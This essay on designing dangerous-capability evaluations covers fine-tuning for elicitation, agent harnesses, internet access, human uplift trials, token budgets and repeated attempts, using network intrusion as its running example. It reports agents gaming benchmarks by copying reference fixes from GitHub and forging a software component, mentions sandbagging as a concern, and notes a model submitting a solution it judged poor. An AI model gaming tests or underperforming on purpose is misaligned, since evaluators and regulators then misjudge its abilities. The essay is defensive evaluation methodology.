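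Wallace and colleagues were right to test what an attacker could turn the model into, and they report results from before and after the training, so readers can see roughly where the gains came from. But "worst-case" is too strong a term, because they acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small and their agent software was simple, and that better versions of either might have raised the scores. The result also covers only one model from 2025, and models have become much better at hacking since then.

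### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or sharpen them?

Most recent models have had a lot of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether this training gives models new abilities. They compared models before and after the training, counting a problem as solved if any of k attempts was correct.

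The trained models did better than the originals with one attempt per problem, but the originals overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the success rate on a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts.

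Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the working behind the original models' correct answers to the hardest problems and found that, for most problems, at least one answer was reached by valid reasoning. They also found that the original models gave a high probability to solutions written by the trained models. They conclude that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on worked reasoning from a stronger one, raised performance at every number of attempts.

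Balasubramanian and colleagues provide some support for this view. In another test of their steering method, they transferred a pattern for mathematical reasoning from a 4-billion-parameter model to the original version of a 14-billion-parameter model. The larger model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose from 61.1% to 71.3%, whereas the developer's further training had raised it to only 67.8%. The original model could apparently achieve much of the same improvement without that training.

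Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) disagree in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*. They accept that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at individual steps, but argue that this can make whole problems newly solvable. If a problem takes five independent steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). At 70% per step, that rises to about 17%.

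They tested this with invented systems of algebra that the models couldn't have seen before. They trained models only on single operations, then gave them problems that chained two to five together. After training, the models could solve some chained problems that they had previously failed no matter how many attempts they had. Success rates on the chained problems correlated with the product of the success rates on the individual steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Some skills got worse during training, because maximizing the average score can lower performance on a few problems while raising it on the rest. Wang and colleagues think the same effect explains why Yue's trained models fell behind the base models when both had many attempts.

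The two sides disagree more about what to call the result than about the result itself. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model if it fails all 128 attempts. But a model with a 0.24% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 128 attempts about 27% of the time, and in 1,000 attempts about 91% of the time. So whether the training created the ability to solve that problem depends on how many attempts we allow the original model, as Li and Liu would expect. The dispute continues, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) contradicts Yue and colleagues in its title.

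For an evaluator, the length of the task matters more than whether we say fine-tuning brings out an ability or teaches it. If a task is short and its result is easy to check, sampling the original model many times may reveal most of what reinforcement learning would achieve. This helps outsiders who can't train the model. It is also a reason to keep testing the original model alongside the trained version, which may have lost the ability to solve some tasks.

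Suppose, by contrast, that a long intrusion takes 300 steps, each of which has to go right. A model that gets 98% of steps right will complete the intrusion about 0.2% of the time, and one that gets 99.5% right about 22% of the time. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so these figures are too pessimistic, but a small gain per step can still turn near-certain failure into frequent success. Sampling the original model a few dozen times wouldn't reveal this. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics, programming and visual problems that a model answers in one go, and they say interaction over many turns might produce new abilities. Their results are therefore a poor reason to skip fine-tuning before a test of network intrusion.

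### When to fine-tune, and what to report

If anyone in the threat model could fine-tune the model, evaluators should fine-tune it too and count the result, whether the training brought out a skill the model already had or taught it a new one.

If nobody in the threat model could fine-tune M, evaluators should still do a small amount as a check. They shouldn't compare the resulting score with the threshold, since no attacker will have the fine-tuned model. But if 20 demonstrations take M from 18 to 22, M probably had most of the skill already, and a customer might be able to bring it out with a prompt. To test this, evaluators should put some of the same demonstrations into the prompt of the original model and run the tasks again. If that raises the score to 20 or more, the hosted model has reached the threshold without fine-tuning. On 40 tasks, a difference of four may also be chance, so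 they should repeat the fine-tuning with different demonstrations before relying on the result.

The training data should consist of good demonstrations from the same domain as the test and exclude whole families of test tasks. If evaluators can recognise success but can't demonstrate it, they can use reinforcement learning, preferably after some supervised training on the best examples they have. Where sandbagging is a concern, they should use both methods. If reinforcement learning brings no improvement, they should leave the cause open until supervised training has failed too. Giving the same training to an older model that is known to be weak at the task helps show how much the data alone can teach.

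The report should give separate scores for the released model, the refusal-free version and the version trained for the domain, so that readers can see how much of the gain came from removing refusals. It should also state how many demonstrations the evaluators used, where the demonstrations came from, how the score rose with more data and which tasks the evaluators kept out of training.

Developers often refuse to let outsiders fine-tune their models. Evaluators can then ask the developer to run the training, following a written procedure, and to test the result on tasks the developer hasn't seen. If the developer refuses that too, evaluators can partly make up for it by using long prompts full of demonstrations and allowing many attempts. They should report who refused what, and avoid claims about what the model could do for people able to train it. For M, they might write: "M solved 18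 of 40 tasks without fine-tuning. The developer did not allow us to fine-tune it. This result does not show what M could do for someone who obtained its weights."

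## Tools, agent software and human help

Evaluators who aren't allowed to fine-tune a model can usually still choose the program that runs it, and that choice can change the score as much as a new model would. On one day in September 2026, the non-profit ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same set of games, 62.7% with one program and 99.9% with another. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which program the testers used, whether or not we count that program as part of the model.

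### What agent software does

A language model has no memory between requests, so before each step the agent software has to send it the instructions and a record of the work so far. The result can depend on what the software includes in that record and which tools it offers.

For a network intrusion, the most important tool is the command line, and small details of its setup matter. In a 2024 experiment with GPT-4, METR found that one open-source agent program performed very poorly until METR added code to shorten long outputs and stop commands that ran too long. If long outputs are not shortened, a single command can fill the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

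A browser lets the model look up documentation or operate a website if the software turns each page into something the model can read. METR's guidelines mention browsing tools that leave out the part of a page the task depends on.

Notes let the model keep a plan or a list of discovered passwords over hundreds of steps. How the software stores them can affect the score. NVIDIA reports that using its own dedicated memory component instead of keeping notes in files raised the score by 11.8 points on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games on which ARC Prize tested Astra.

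When the record of a task outgrows the context window, the software can drop the oldest messages or have the model summarise them, which developers call compaction. Dropping messages loses early discoveries completely. Summaries lose less, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that each one can leave out details such as why an attempted repair failed. OpenAI's coding product, Codex, has an experimental feature that lets Astra keep notes and search the earlier text instead of relying on summaries.

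### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how ARC Prize scores efficiency as well as success. For each level, it divides the number of actions a typical human player needed by the number the model needed, and squares the result. A model that takes 100 actions where a person took 10 scores 1% on that level, and a level it doesn't finish scores zero. Astra's total of 62.7% is therefore not the share of games it solved.

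ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost of each run, at six levels of reasoning effort (costs here are to the nearest thousand dollars):

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
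| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The two headline scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, but the choice of program affected the scores much more. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter than its best score in the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter also cost less at every effort level. ARC Prize doesn't average over repeated runs, so the small differences among the Provider Adapter scores may be due to chance.

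The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and, between actions, preserves only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and it compacts the conversation when it gets long.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained two months earlier why this matters so much. The official program of the time gave GPT-5.6 Sol its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so Sol had to work out the game again before every move. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the program also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI trains its models to work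 with these features and uses them in its products, so the official program held Sol back in the way Harding and Sharadin warned identical conditions could.

According to ARC Prize, the Standard score shows how models compare under one minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter score shows how well a model performs with the memory features its developer designed for it. It now publishes both scores with labels. It thinks a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions. ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

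OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". A footnote disclosed that OpenAI had changed two settings to better match real-world performance, and said the changes weren't aimed at this benchmark. That seems a fair description of the settings, but OpenAI's table compares Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which isn't a like-for-like comparison. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. TNW admits that its own launch coverage repeated the mismatched comparison.

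The higher score is usually the relevant one for evaluating dangerous capabilities. Suppose these games stood in for a dangerous skill and the threshold were 80%. Astra would score below it in the Standard harness. But the Provider Adapter uses documented features that any developer can switch on, so an attacker with API access would have a model that scores well above the threshold.

ARC Prize also reports a third set-up, called PRO-LONG, in which Astra could write and run its own code. For one maze game, it wrote a route finder, then added programs to handle combat and predict guards' movements. The human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

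### When better software helps

In METR's 2024 experiment, better agent software raised the share of tasks GPT-4 completed from 30% to 38%. The result is now mainly of historical interest, but the experiment is still a good example of how to change the software in stages while keeping the model fixed. METR first switched to OpenAI's own format for messages and tool calls, then added tools for editing files, browsing and viewing images, and finally added a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, to choose between actions. METR thought the gain might be larger on dangerous tasks, because OpenAI had probably done less to prepare GPT-4 for those.

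Later comparisons disagree about how much the software matters, but some found large effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites tests on a small set of programming tasks in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent, a program designed for such work, and 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, respectively. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study of 66 configurations in which the models' rankings reversed from one program to another.

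METR (2026) found no statistically significant difference between models' performance in its own general-purpose agent software and in Claude Code or Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models. It ran the comparison in February to check whether using its own software made it underestimate models. It measured each model's time horizon, roughly the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time. It then resampled the results many times to see how often each program would come out ahead. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct, a simple loop of acting and reading the result, in 50.7% of the samples. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe, METR's more elaborate program, in only 14.5%.

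METR suggests that this is because people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, checking the work as it progresses, whereas its tests have no user. GPT-5 ended many runs in Codex by offering to do more work if the user wanted it. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code completed a four-step plan, found that the solution was poor and submitted it anyway. METR also quadrupled the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, but the result barely changed. METR didn't test the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI trained specifically for Codex, which might have done better there.

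These findings are consistent with each other if most of the benefit comes from giving the model everything it needs. A program that discards the model's reasoning, or gives it clumsy tools for editing code, can cut the score by half or more. Choosing between two competent programs may make little difference. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* lists a case in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent software, also finds that complexity doesn't predict success. On the programming benchmark it examines, scores ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% for GPT-4o but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. Mediocre software may affect newer models less, though the survey took its scores from different sources, which didn't all use the same programs.

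The effect of the software also depends on the type of task. In *SpatialBench* (2025), which tests the analysis of biological data, better software helped Opus 4.5 mainly on tasks with many steps. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests investment banking work, the choice among three programs had a modest effect on quality and a substantial effect on running time. A network intrusion has many steps, so evaluators should assume that the software affects a model's performance on it until they have checked.

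Chance can exaggerate these effects. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing one software setting moved GPT-4o's success rate by 27 percentage points. But there were 15 tasks with one attempt each, so the difference was four tasks.

### Choosing software, tools and hints

Using the same agent software for every model helps evaluators compare models or follow progress over time. For a decision about safeguards, they should also try software designed for the model being tested, because an attacker will use whatever works. In *AgencyBench* (2026), Opus 4.5 did 20.5% better in Anthropic's software than in a general program, on ten scenarios. METR found no such advantage, so evaluators should not assume they know which will perform better. They can run a simple program and the developer's own on the practice tasks, then use the better one in the real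 test.

Software can also fit the test too closely. ARC Prize hired researchers to build programs for three of its public games, then tried them on the rest of the public set. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without such a program and 97.1% with one, but on another game it scored 0% either way. *ARC-AGI-3* therefore excludes any software designed for these games from its official scores, because the benchmark should measure the general intelligence of the model, not of the people who wrote the software.

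A threat evaluation should allow software designed for breaking into networks, because criminals will use it. Evaluators should exclude software that someone wrote with knowledge of the test tasks, because it may contain part of the solution. The simplest safeguard is to finish the software on practice tasks and stop changing it before anyone opens the real ones. Evaluators can make an exception to imitate an attacker who spends months on a single company and builds tools for its network, but the score then applies only to targets the attacker has studied as thoroughly.

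Hints, like tools, can help a model complete a task. METR allows a hint if the same text could go into the prompt for every task. The set-up can therefore include the current date, an explanation of how the tools work or general facts about what language models are good at. If the model needs a fact that helps with only one task, METR counts the lack of that fact as a real limitation of the model. For M, "Try default passwords before writing an exploit" would be acceptable in every prompt, but "The flaw is in the image upload page" would give away part of one task.

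Developers also give models general hints. On a test of code quality, OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions to avoid unnecessary test files and follow the project's conventions, similar to those it gives Astra in Codex. Including these instructions is reasonable for estimating the code quality Codex users will get. If the test is used to compare Astra with another company's model, that model should get equivalent instructions.

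### Internet access

An attacker will nearly always have internet access, so testing a model without it can understate what the attacker could do with the model. But internet access also lets the model look up the answers. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a benchmark that asks models to repair real software whose repairs are public. One frontier model copied the reference solution from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

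Copying answers inflated the model's score, but the model could solve about two thirds of the 351 affected tasks without copying. Counting all of them as failures would have badly underestimated its ability. Rerunning the tasks with the source of the answers blocked gives a better estimate.

Dan and colleagues now let the test computer connect only to the model, and have removed the history of later changes from the project files. Some agents that couldn't download a fix forged a software component the project relied on, so the researchers also apply each agent's changes to a clean copy of the project before grading it.

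Models can also leak information through web search. According to its testing policy, ARC Prize doesn't allow web search because the model might reveal private test material in its queries.

Blocking the network doesn't remove what the model learnt in training. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100%. OpenAI was concerned that training on old flaws might have affected the results, so it built a version using flaws from the previous three months, on which Astra scored 39.0%. The new flaws may have been harder, so we can't attribute the whole drop to memory. But 39.0% is probably the better guide to how Astra would do with a flaw that nobody has written about.

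Ideally, evaluators write new tasks, publish nothing about them and give the model internet access, with tight containment and a record of every page it visits. If they have to use public tasks, they can give the model an offline copy of ordinary documentation and block the rest of the internet. They should then state that the result leaves out whatever an attacker could gain from a live search.

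### Human help as a setting

M scored 18 with no human help once a task had started. The criminal group in the earlier example includes competent programmers, who could notice when M goes wrong and correct it. Evaluators should therefore decide what human help to allow, as they do with tools, and match it to the actor they have in mind. People might approve commands, answer M's questions, correct its mistakes or do part of the work.

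Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend testing people without AI, the AI without people, and the two together. People in the first group should still have web search and other ordinary resources, since a real attacker would. From these results, Vaccaro and colleagues calculate two ratios:

- Uplift = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people alone
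- Synergy = performance of people with AI ÷ the better of people alone and AI alone

Suppose programmers like those in the group solve 6 of the 40 intrusion tasks without M, M solves 18 alone, and together they solve 24. Uplift is 24 ÷ 6 = 4, and synergy is 24 ÷ 18, or about 1.3. M alone is below the threshold of 20, but the group using M is above it. If the developer is worried about what the group could do, 24 is the better figure.

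The uplift ratio becomes infinite if nobody succeeds without AI. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a sign that the model has given people an ability they lacked, but in a small trial it may mean much less. With 20 people in each group, one success with AI and none without would produce an infinite ratio, and that success could easily be luck.

### The 2026 trial of novices

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of this kind, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 novices did laboratory work, some with access to AI models from mid-2025 and the others with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. For individual tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success by 1.4 (interval 0.74 to 2.62).

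These two results point in opposite directions, but neither is precise. If the groups were about equal in size, roughly four people finished the sequence with AI and five without. Even if ten had finished with AI, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The interval for individual tasks ranges from a slight disadvantage from using AI to more than a doubling of success. The trial therefore doesn't show that the models made no difference, but it is good evidence against a very large effect, such as the fivefold increase that Vaccaro and colleagues suggest as an example of what a study should be able to detect.

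The participants' skill at using the models may explain part of the result, but we can't determine how much from these figures. A novice may not know which details to mention or when an answer is wrong, or may get perfect instructions and then contaminate the sample. To separate these causes, researchers could train half of the AI group to use the model well. They could also have an expert question the model and a trained technician follow its instructions exactly. Poor use of the model was an important obstacle if the trained novices did much better than the rest. If even the technician failed, the instructions were probably at fault.

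For a threat model about novices, the test should include clumsy prompting, because real novices prompt clumsily too. But a determined attacker can practise for months, and people in general are becoming more familiar with these models. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that studies specify how familiar participants are with the model and, where possible, vary it. Without that, the trial estimates what mid-2025 models did for these participants, but is much weaker evidence of what the same models could do for a skilled user, and weaker still for the models of late 2026.

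A trial of novices can show whether people understand a model's advice, notice its errors and manage the physical work, and how much they could have done using a search engine instead. An automated test in which a model corrects a laboratory protocol measures none of this. A model can score high on such a test and still give novices no uplift if they can't carry out the corrected steps.

Automated tests can find abilities that novices don't know how to use. Evaluators can try many prompts and tools, repeat each task hundreds of times and test a new model within days, whereas a large trial with human participants can take months. An automated test can also cover every step of an attack that happens entirely on computers, but laboratory work still requires a person to handle the equipment, unless the threat model includes robots.

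Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to learn how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then predicting the uplift of new models from their scores. They would run new trials only for spot checks and for models with high predicted uplift. This could save a lot of time, but it needs many comparable trials, and they found that existing studies are often too small or lack control groups. The predictions would also be least reliable for models much stronger than any in the earlier trials. Until there are more trials, evaluators could use the existing ones to find the steps where novices most often fail, then test whether each new model can talk a novice through them.

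## Token budgets, repeated attempts and feedback

After choosing the model version, the training and the agent software, evaluators still have to set the token budget and the number of attempts. These determine how much computation the model uses at test time, meaning while it works on the task.

In a budget of tens of millions of tokens, most of the tokens are earlier text that the model rereads. The agent software sends the model a record of the task so far before every step, and evaluators usually count the whole record each time. If the record averages 100,000 tokens, a 200-step intrusion uses 20 million tokens, though the model may have written only a few hundred thousand of them.

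A token budget can go into one long attempt or several short ones. A long attempt gives the model time to explore and to find and fix its mistakes. Several short attempts let it start over, which helps if it tends to commit early to a bad plan.

### Success as a curve over tokens

If evaluators record how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded, they can work out the success rate for every budget up to the largest one they tested. UK AISI's June 2026 paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, defines the curve as

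S(t) = (1/N) × (sum of the scores of all runs that reached their final score within t tokens)

Here N is the number of runs, and on most tests a run scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. S(10 million) is then the share of runs that succeeded within 10 million tokens.

Using long runs to estimate how a model would perform on a small token budget assumes that it would have worked the same way with a smaller budget. That is reasonable if the model isn't told its budget, as in *Beyond Success Rate*. A model told that it has only 2 million tokens might skip its checks and answer sooner.

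The paper also measures whether the curve is still rising at the cap, the largest budget tested:

slope at the cap = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

y is the success rate in percent. Dividing by log₁₀(2), about 0.30, converts the gain from the last doubling into a gain per tenfold increase in tokens. Suppose that 20% of Model M's runs had succeeded by 10 million tokens and 25% by 20 million. The slope is 5 ÷ 0.30, or about 17 points per tenfold increase. M would probably do better with more tokens, so 25% is only a lower bound.

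The researchers call remaining growth weak if the slope is below 1, meaning the last doubling of the token budget added less than 0.3 percentage points. A small test can't measure growth that finely. With 40 tasks and five runs of each, a single success in the second half of the budget adds 0.5 percentage points, so one lucky run determines whether growth counts as weak.

### How much larger budgets added

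The main experiment covered six models on five benchmarks. Existing results from two of UK AISI's cyber tests brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks, though only two models were tested on all seven. Each model had five runs per task in each of two conditions. In one, it received oracle feedback, which showed whether each answer it submitted was correct. In the other, it received only an acknowledgement of its answer. The cyber tests always used oracle feedback.

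Models could submit up to 999 answers in a run. To avoid paying for repetition, the researchers had another language model end the run if three or more answers in a row were essentially the same.

The table shows how much performance rose between a typical published budget and the cap, averaged over the six models and both conditions. The last column also gives the reported spread.

| Benchmark | Subject | Typical published budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain in points |
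|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Repairing real software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

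The spreads on the first two benchmarks are almost as large as the gains, so the averages poorly predict the gain for any single model. The FrontierMath result also comes from only 12 problems, and newer models may have been trained on some of them.

The small gains on the two software benchmarks are measured from larger starting budgets than the gain reported in UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a blog post about the same research. The post reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on software tasks, and it names TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. The paper instead starts from the largest budgets used in published tests, which ranged from about 0.9 million to 7.3 million tokens on TerminalBench and from about 0.5 million to 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come below the largest published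 budgets, and an evaluator with a 1-million-token budget would miss it.

The 25% may also be a relative increase rather than a gain in percentage points; the post doesn't specify which. A rise from 56% to 70%, for example, is a relative increase of 25% but a gain of only 14 percentage points.

Readers often can't tell where on the curve a published score lies. Of the 61 published sources the paper checked, 42 gave no token budget and 28 didn't state how many answers the model could submit.

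### Cyber tasks and time horizons

More tokens helped more consistently on cyber tasks. In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, all ten models tested on 71 short hacking challenges were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, so going from 25 million to 50 million tokens helped about as much as going from 2.5 million to 5 million, but used ten times as many extra tokens.

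Long tasks need the largest budgets. "The Last Ones" is a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model that UK AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, with up to 100 million tokens, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. A team that stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have scored both models at zero. That score would be accurate for the smaller budget but would mislead a company whose attackers can pay for 100 million tokens.

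For each of 289 software and cyber tasks, UK AISI compared the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve it. The tokens rose roughly in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs roughly 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. Evaluators can use this for a first guess at a budget, but they should then allow considerably more, because the relationship describes only the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task. A budget set at that level would cut off most of the other successful runs.

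A fixed token budget also lowers a model's estimated time horizon, because it runs out on long tasks first. METR's time horizons are for tasks that a model completes half the time, whereas UK AISI uses a success rate of 80%. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to 14.

The budget also changed how fast models appeared to improve. For models from the past year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the horizon doubled every five months at the smaller budget, it would double about every three months at the larger one. The likely reason is that newer models make better use of extra tokens. In the June paper, newer models solved harder tasks and succeeded more consistently on most benchmarks, while token savings were less widespread.

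The 14-hour figure is rough. In May, the longest task in the set took 12 hours, so unless UK AISI has since added longer ones, the estimate is longer than any task the models attempted. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with 2.5 million tokens.

UK AISI keeps the cap at 2.5 million tokens for tracking progress, though it acknowledges that this understates what models can do. Without a cap, the best models succeed so often that their time horizons can't be calculated. A fixed cap is a sensible way to compare models over time, provided readers know that a different cap would give a different trend. But a regulator deciding whether a model needs safeguards shouldn't use the 2-hour figure, since attackers don't have to stop at 2.5 million tokens.

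### When more tokens don't help

On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within 16,000 tokens. They had no tools, so thinking for longer didn't let them look up a medical fact they were missing or test an answer.

Cybersecurity contains both kinds of task. In *Beyond Success Rate*, raising the spending limit for DeepSeek v4 Flash from $0.80 to $2.10 per attempt increased its success on offensive tasks from 76.1% to 86.4%. On defensive investigations, which involve searching security logs, doubling the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Evaluators who find a plateau on one kind of security task should therefore not assume that it applies to another.

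Agents can also use extra tokens to refine a poor plan. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studies agents whose job is to improve other models through further training. More tokens helped on an easier benchmark. On AIME 2025, a set of hard mathematics problems, about 14 million additional tokens raised the score by only one problem, which could have been chance. The agents had mostly kept refining their initial strategy.

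UK AISI suggests that more computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. This fits most of these results, but it doesn't explain why scores levelled off on SWE-Bench Pro, where models can run code.

A flat curve may also result from how the test was run. In the June paper, more than 90% of the runs without feedback on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro ended because the model kept giving the same answer. A higher cap would have made no difference to those runs, but a fresh start or a different prompt might have. Evaluators who find a plateau should check why the runs ended before they conclude the model has reached its limit.

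### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Evaluators should apply the formula to each task separately, because applying it to an average over tasks gives the wrong answer. Suppose M solves one task in 20% of attempts and never solves another. Its average is 10%, so the formula would predict 65% after ten attempts. In fact, M would have an 89% chance of solving the first task and no chance of solving the second, for an average of about 45%.

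A long run of failures also gives little reassurance. Even if M fails 100 times out of 100, its true success rate could be about 3%. By the formula, an attacker who made another 100 attempts would then have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

All of this assumes someone who can recognise the successful attempt. Ten attempts with a 10% chance of success each give a 65% chance of at least one correct answer, but a person who can't tell which answer is correct and picks one at random still has a 10% chance of being right. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information, combining three runs of GPT-5.6 Terra by consensus or majority vote changed the average score by −0.2 and +0.5 points respectively. Using the answer key to pick the best of the three raised it by 4.5 points.

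Repeated attempts increase the chance of a grading error in the same way. A grader that wrongly accepts 5% of bad answers will accept at least one of ten bad answers about 40% of the time. The June paper estimated this error rate at 0.05% on Humanity's Last Exam, which is too low to matter for ten attempts.

### Who gets feedback in real life?

Oracle feedback, in which the program tells a model whether each answer is right, made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Letting models submit further answers raised their success rate by 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and by 9.3 points without it. The evaluation left out multiple-choice questions, because a model that learns whether each guess is right can work through the options.

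On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 points without it. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether a run eventually succeeded. Models could run code on all three, so they already had some way to test their answers.

A user with no way to check answers would gain even less than the 9.3 points, because the researchers counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct, whether or not anyone, including the model, could have told which. When they scored only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks, so the model itself may be able to do part of the checking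 for users.

To decide whether to give feedback in a test, evaluators should ask how the person in the threat model would find out that an attempt had worked:

| Person | How they would know | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal looking for a flaw in software he can download | The attack works on his own copy | Feedback and many attempts |
| Criminal breaking into a company's network | He gets in, but failures may alert the company | Feedback and few attempts |
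| Novice following laboratory instructions | The experiment works or fails, perhaps weeks later | Few attempts, with delayed feedback |
| Someone asking a question they can't answer themselves | They don't, unless they consult an expert | No feedback, and only the final answer counts |

The first criminal has nearly the equivalent of oracle feedback, because he can run M overnight against his own copy, ignore every failure and use the one attack that works. The novice also learns eventually whether an attempt worked, but each one uses up materials and time, and a failed experiment may not reveal which instruction was wrong. A biology test that lets the model submit answers until one is right would therefore overestimate how much M could help the novice.

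A test can also give a model more informative feedback than a real attacker would get. Confirming each correct step of an intrusion reveals which path to follow, whereas a real network may give no sign of progress until the end. In UK AISI's cyber tests, models received feedback only on whether they had completed the task.

### One long attempt or several short ones

The June paper also compared one long attempt with ten attempts, each a tenth as long. At the cap, splitting the budget raised average success on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5% to 65.3%. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, ten short attempts did better than one long one only when the total budget was close to the cap, because with smaller budgets each attempt was too short to make progress. Newer models gained less from splitting, and on FrontierMath three of the six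 did worse.

The largest gain was on HealthBench, from 50.1% to 78.4%, but some of it may be grading error. The language model that marked the answers often gave scores well above or below those of two stronger models. When the best of ten attempts counts, one answer marked too high is enough for a success, so errors in both directions don't average out, contrary to what the researchers argue.

In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) looked for when starting over becomes a better use of tokens than continuing. They gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on problems such as packing shapes tightly, where every solution gets a numerical score. They compared each agent's progress with a strategy of repeatedly starting over and keeping the best result. With that strategy, the best of n attempts beats the best of m others with probability n/(n + m), because every attempt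 is equally likely to get the top score. Someone with ten times as many attempts as a rival therefore wins 10 times out of 11.

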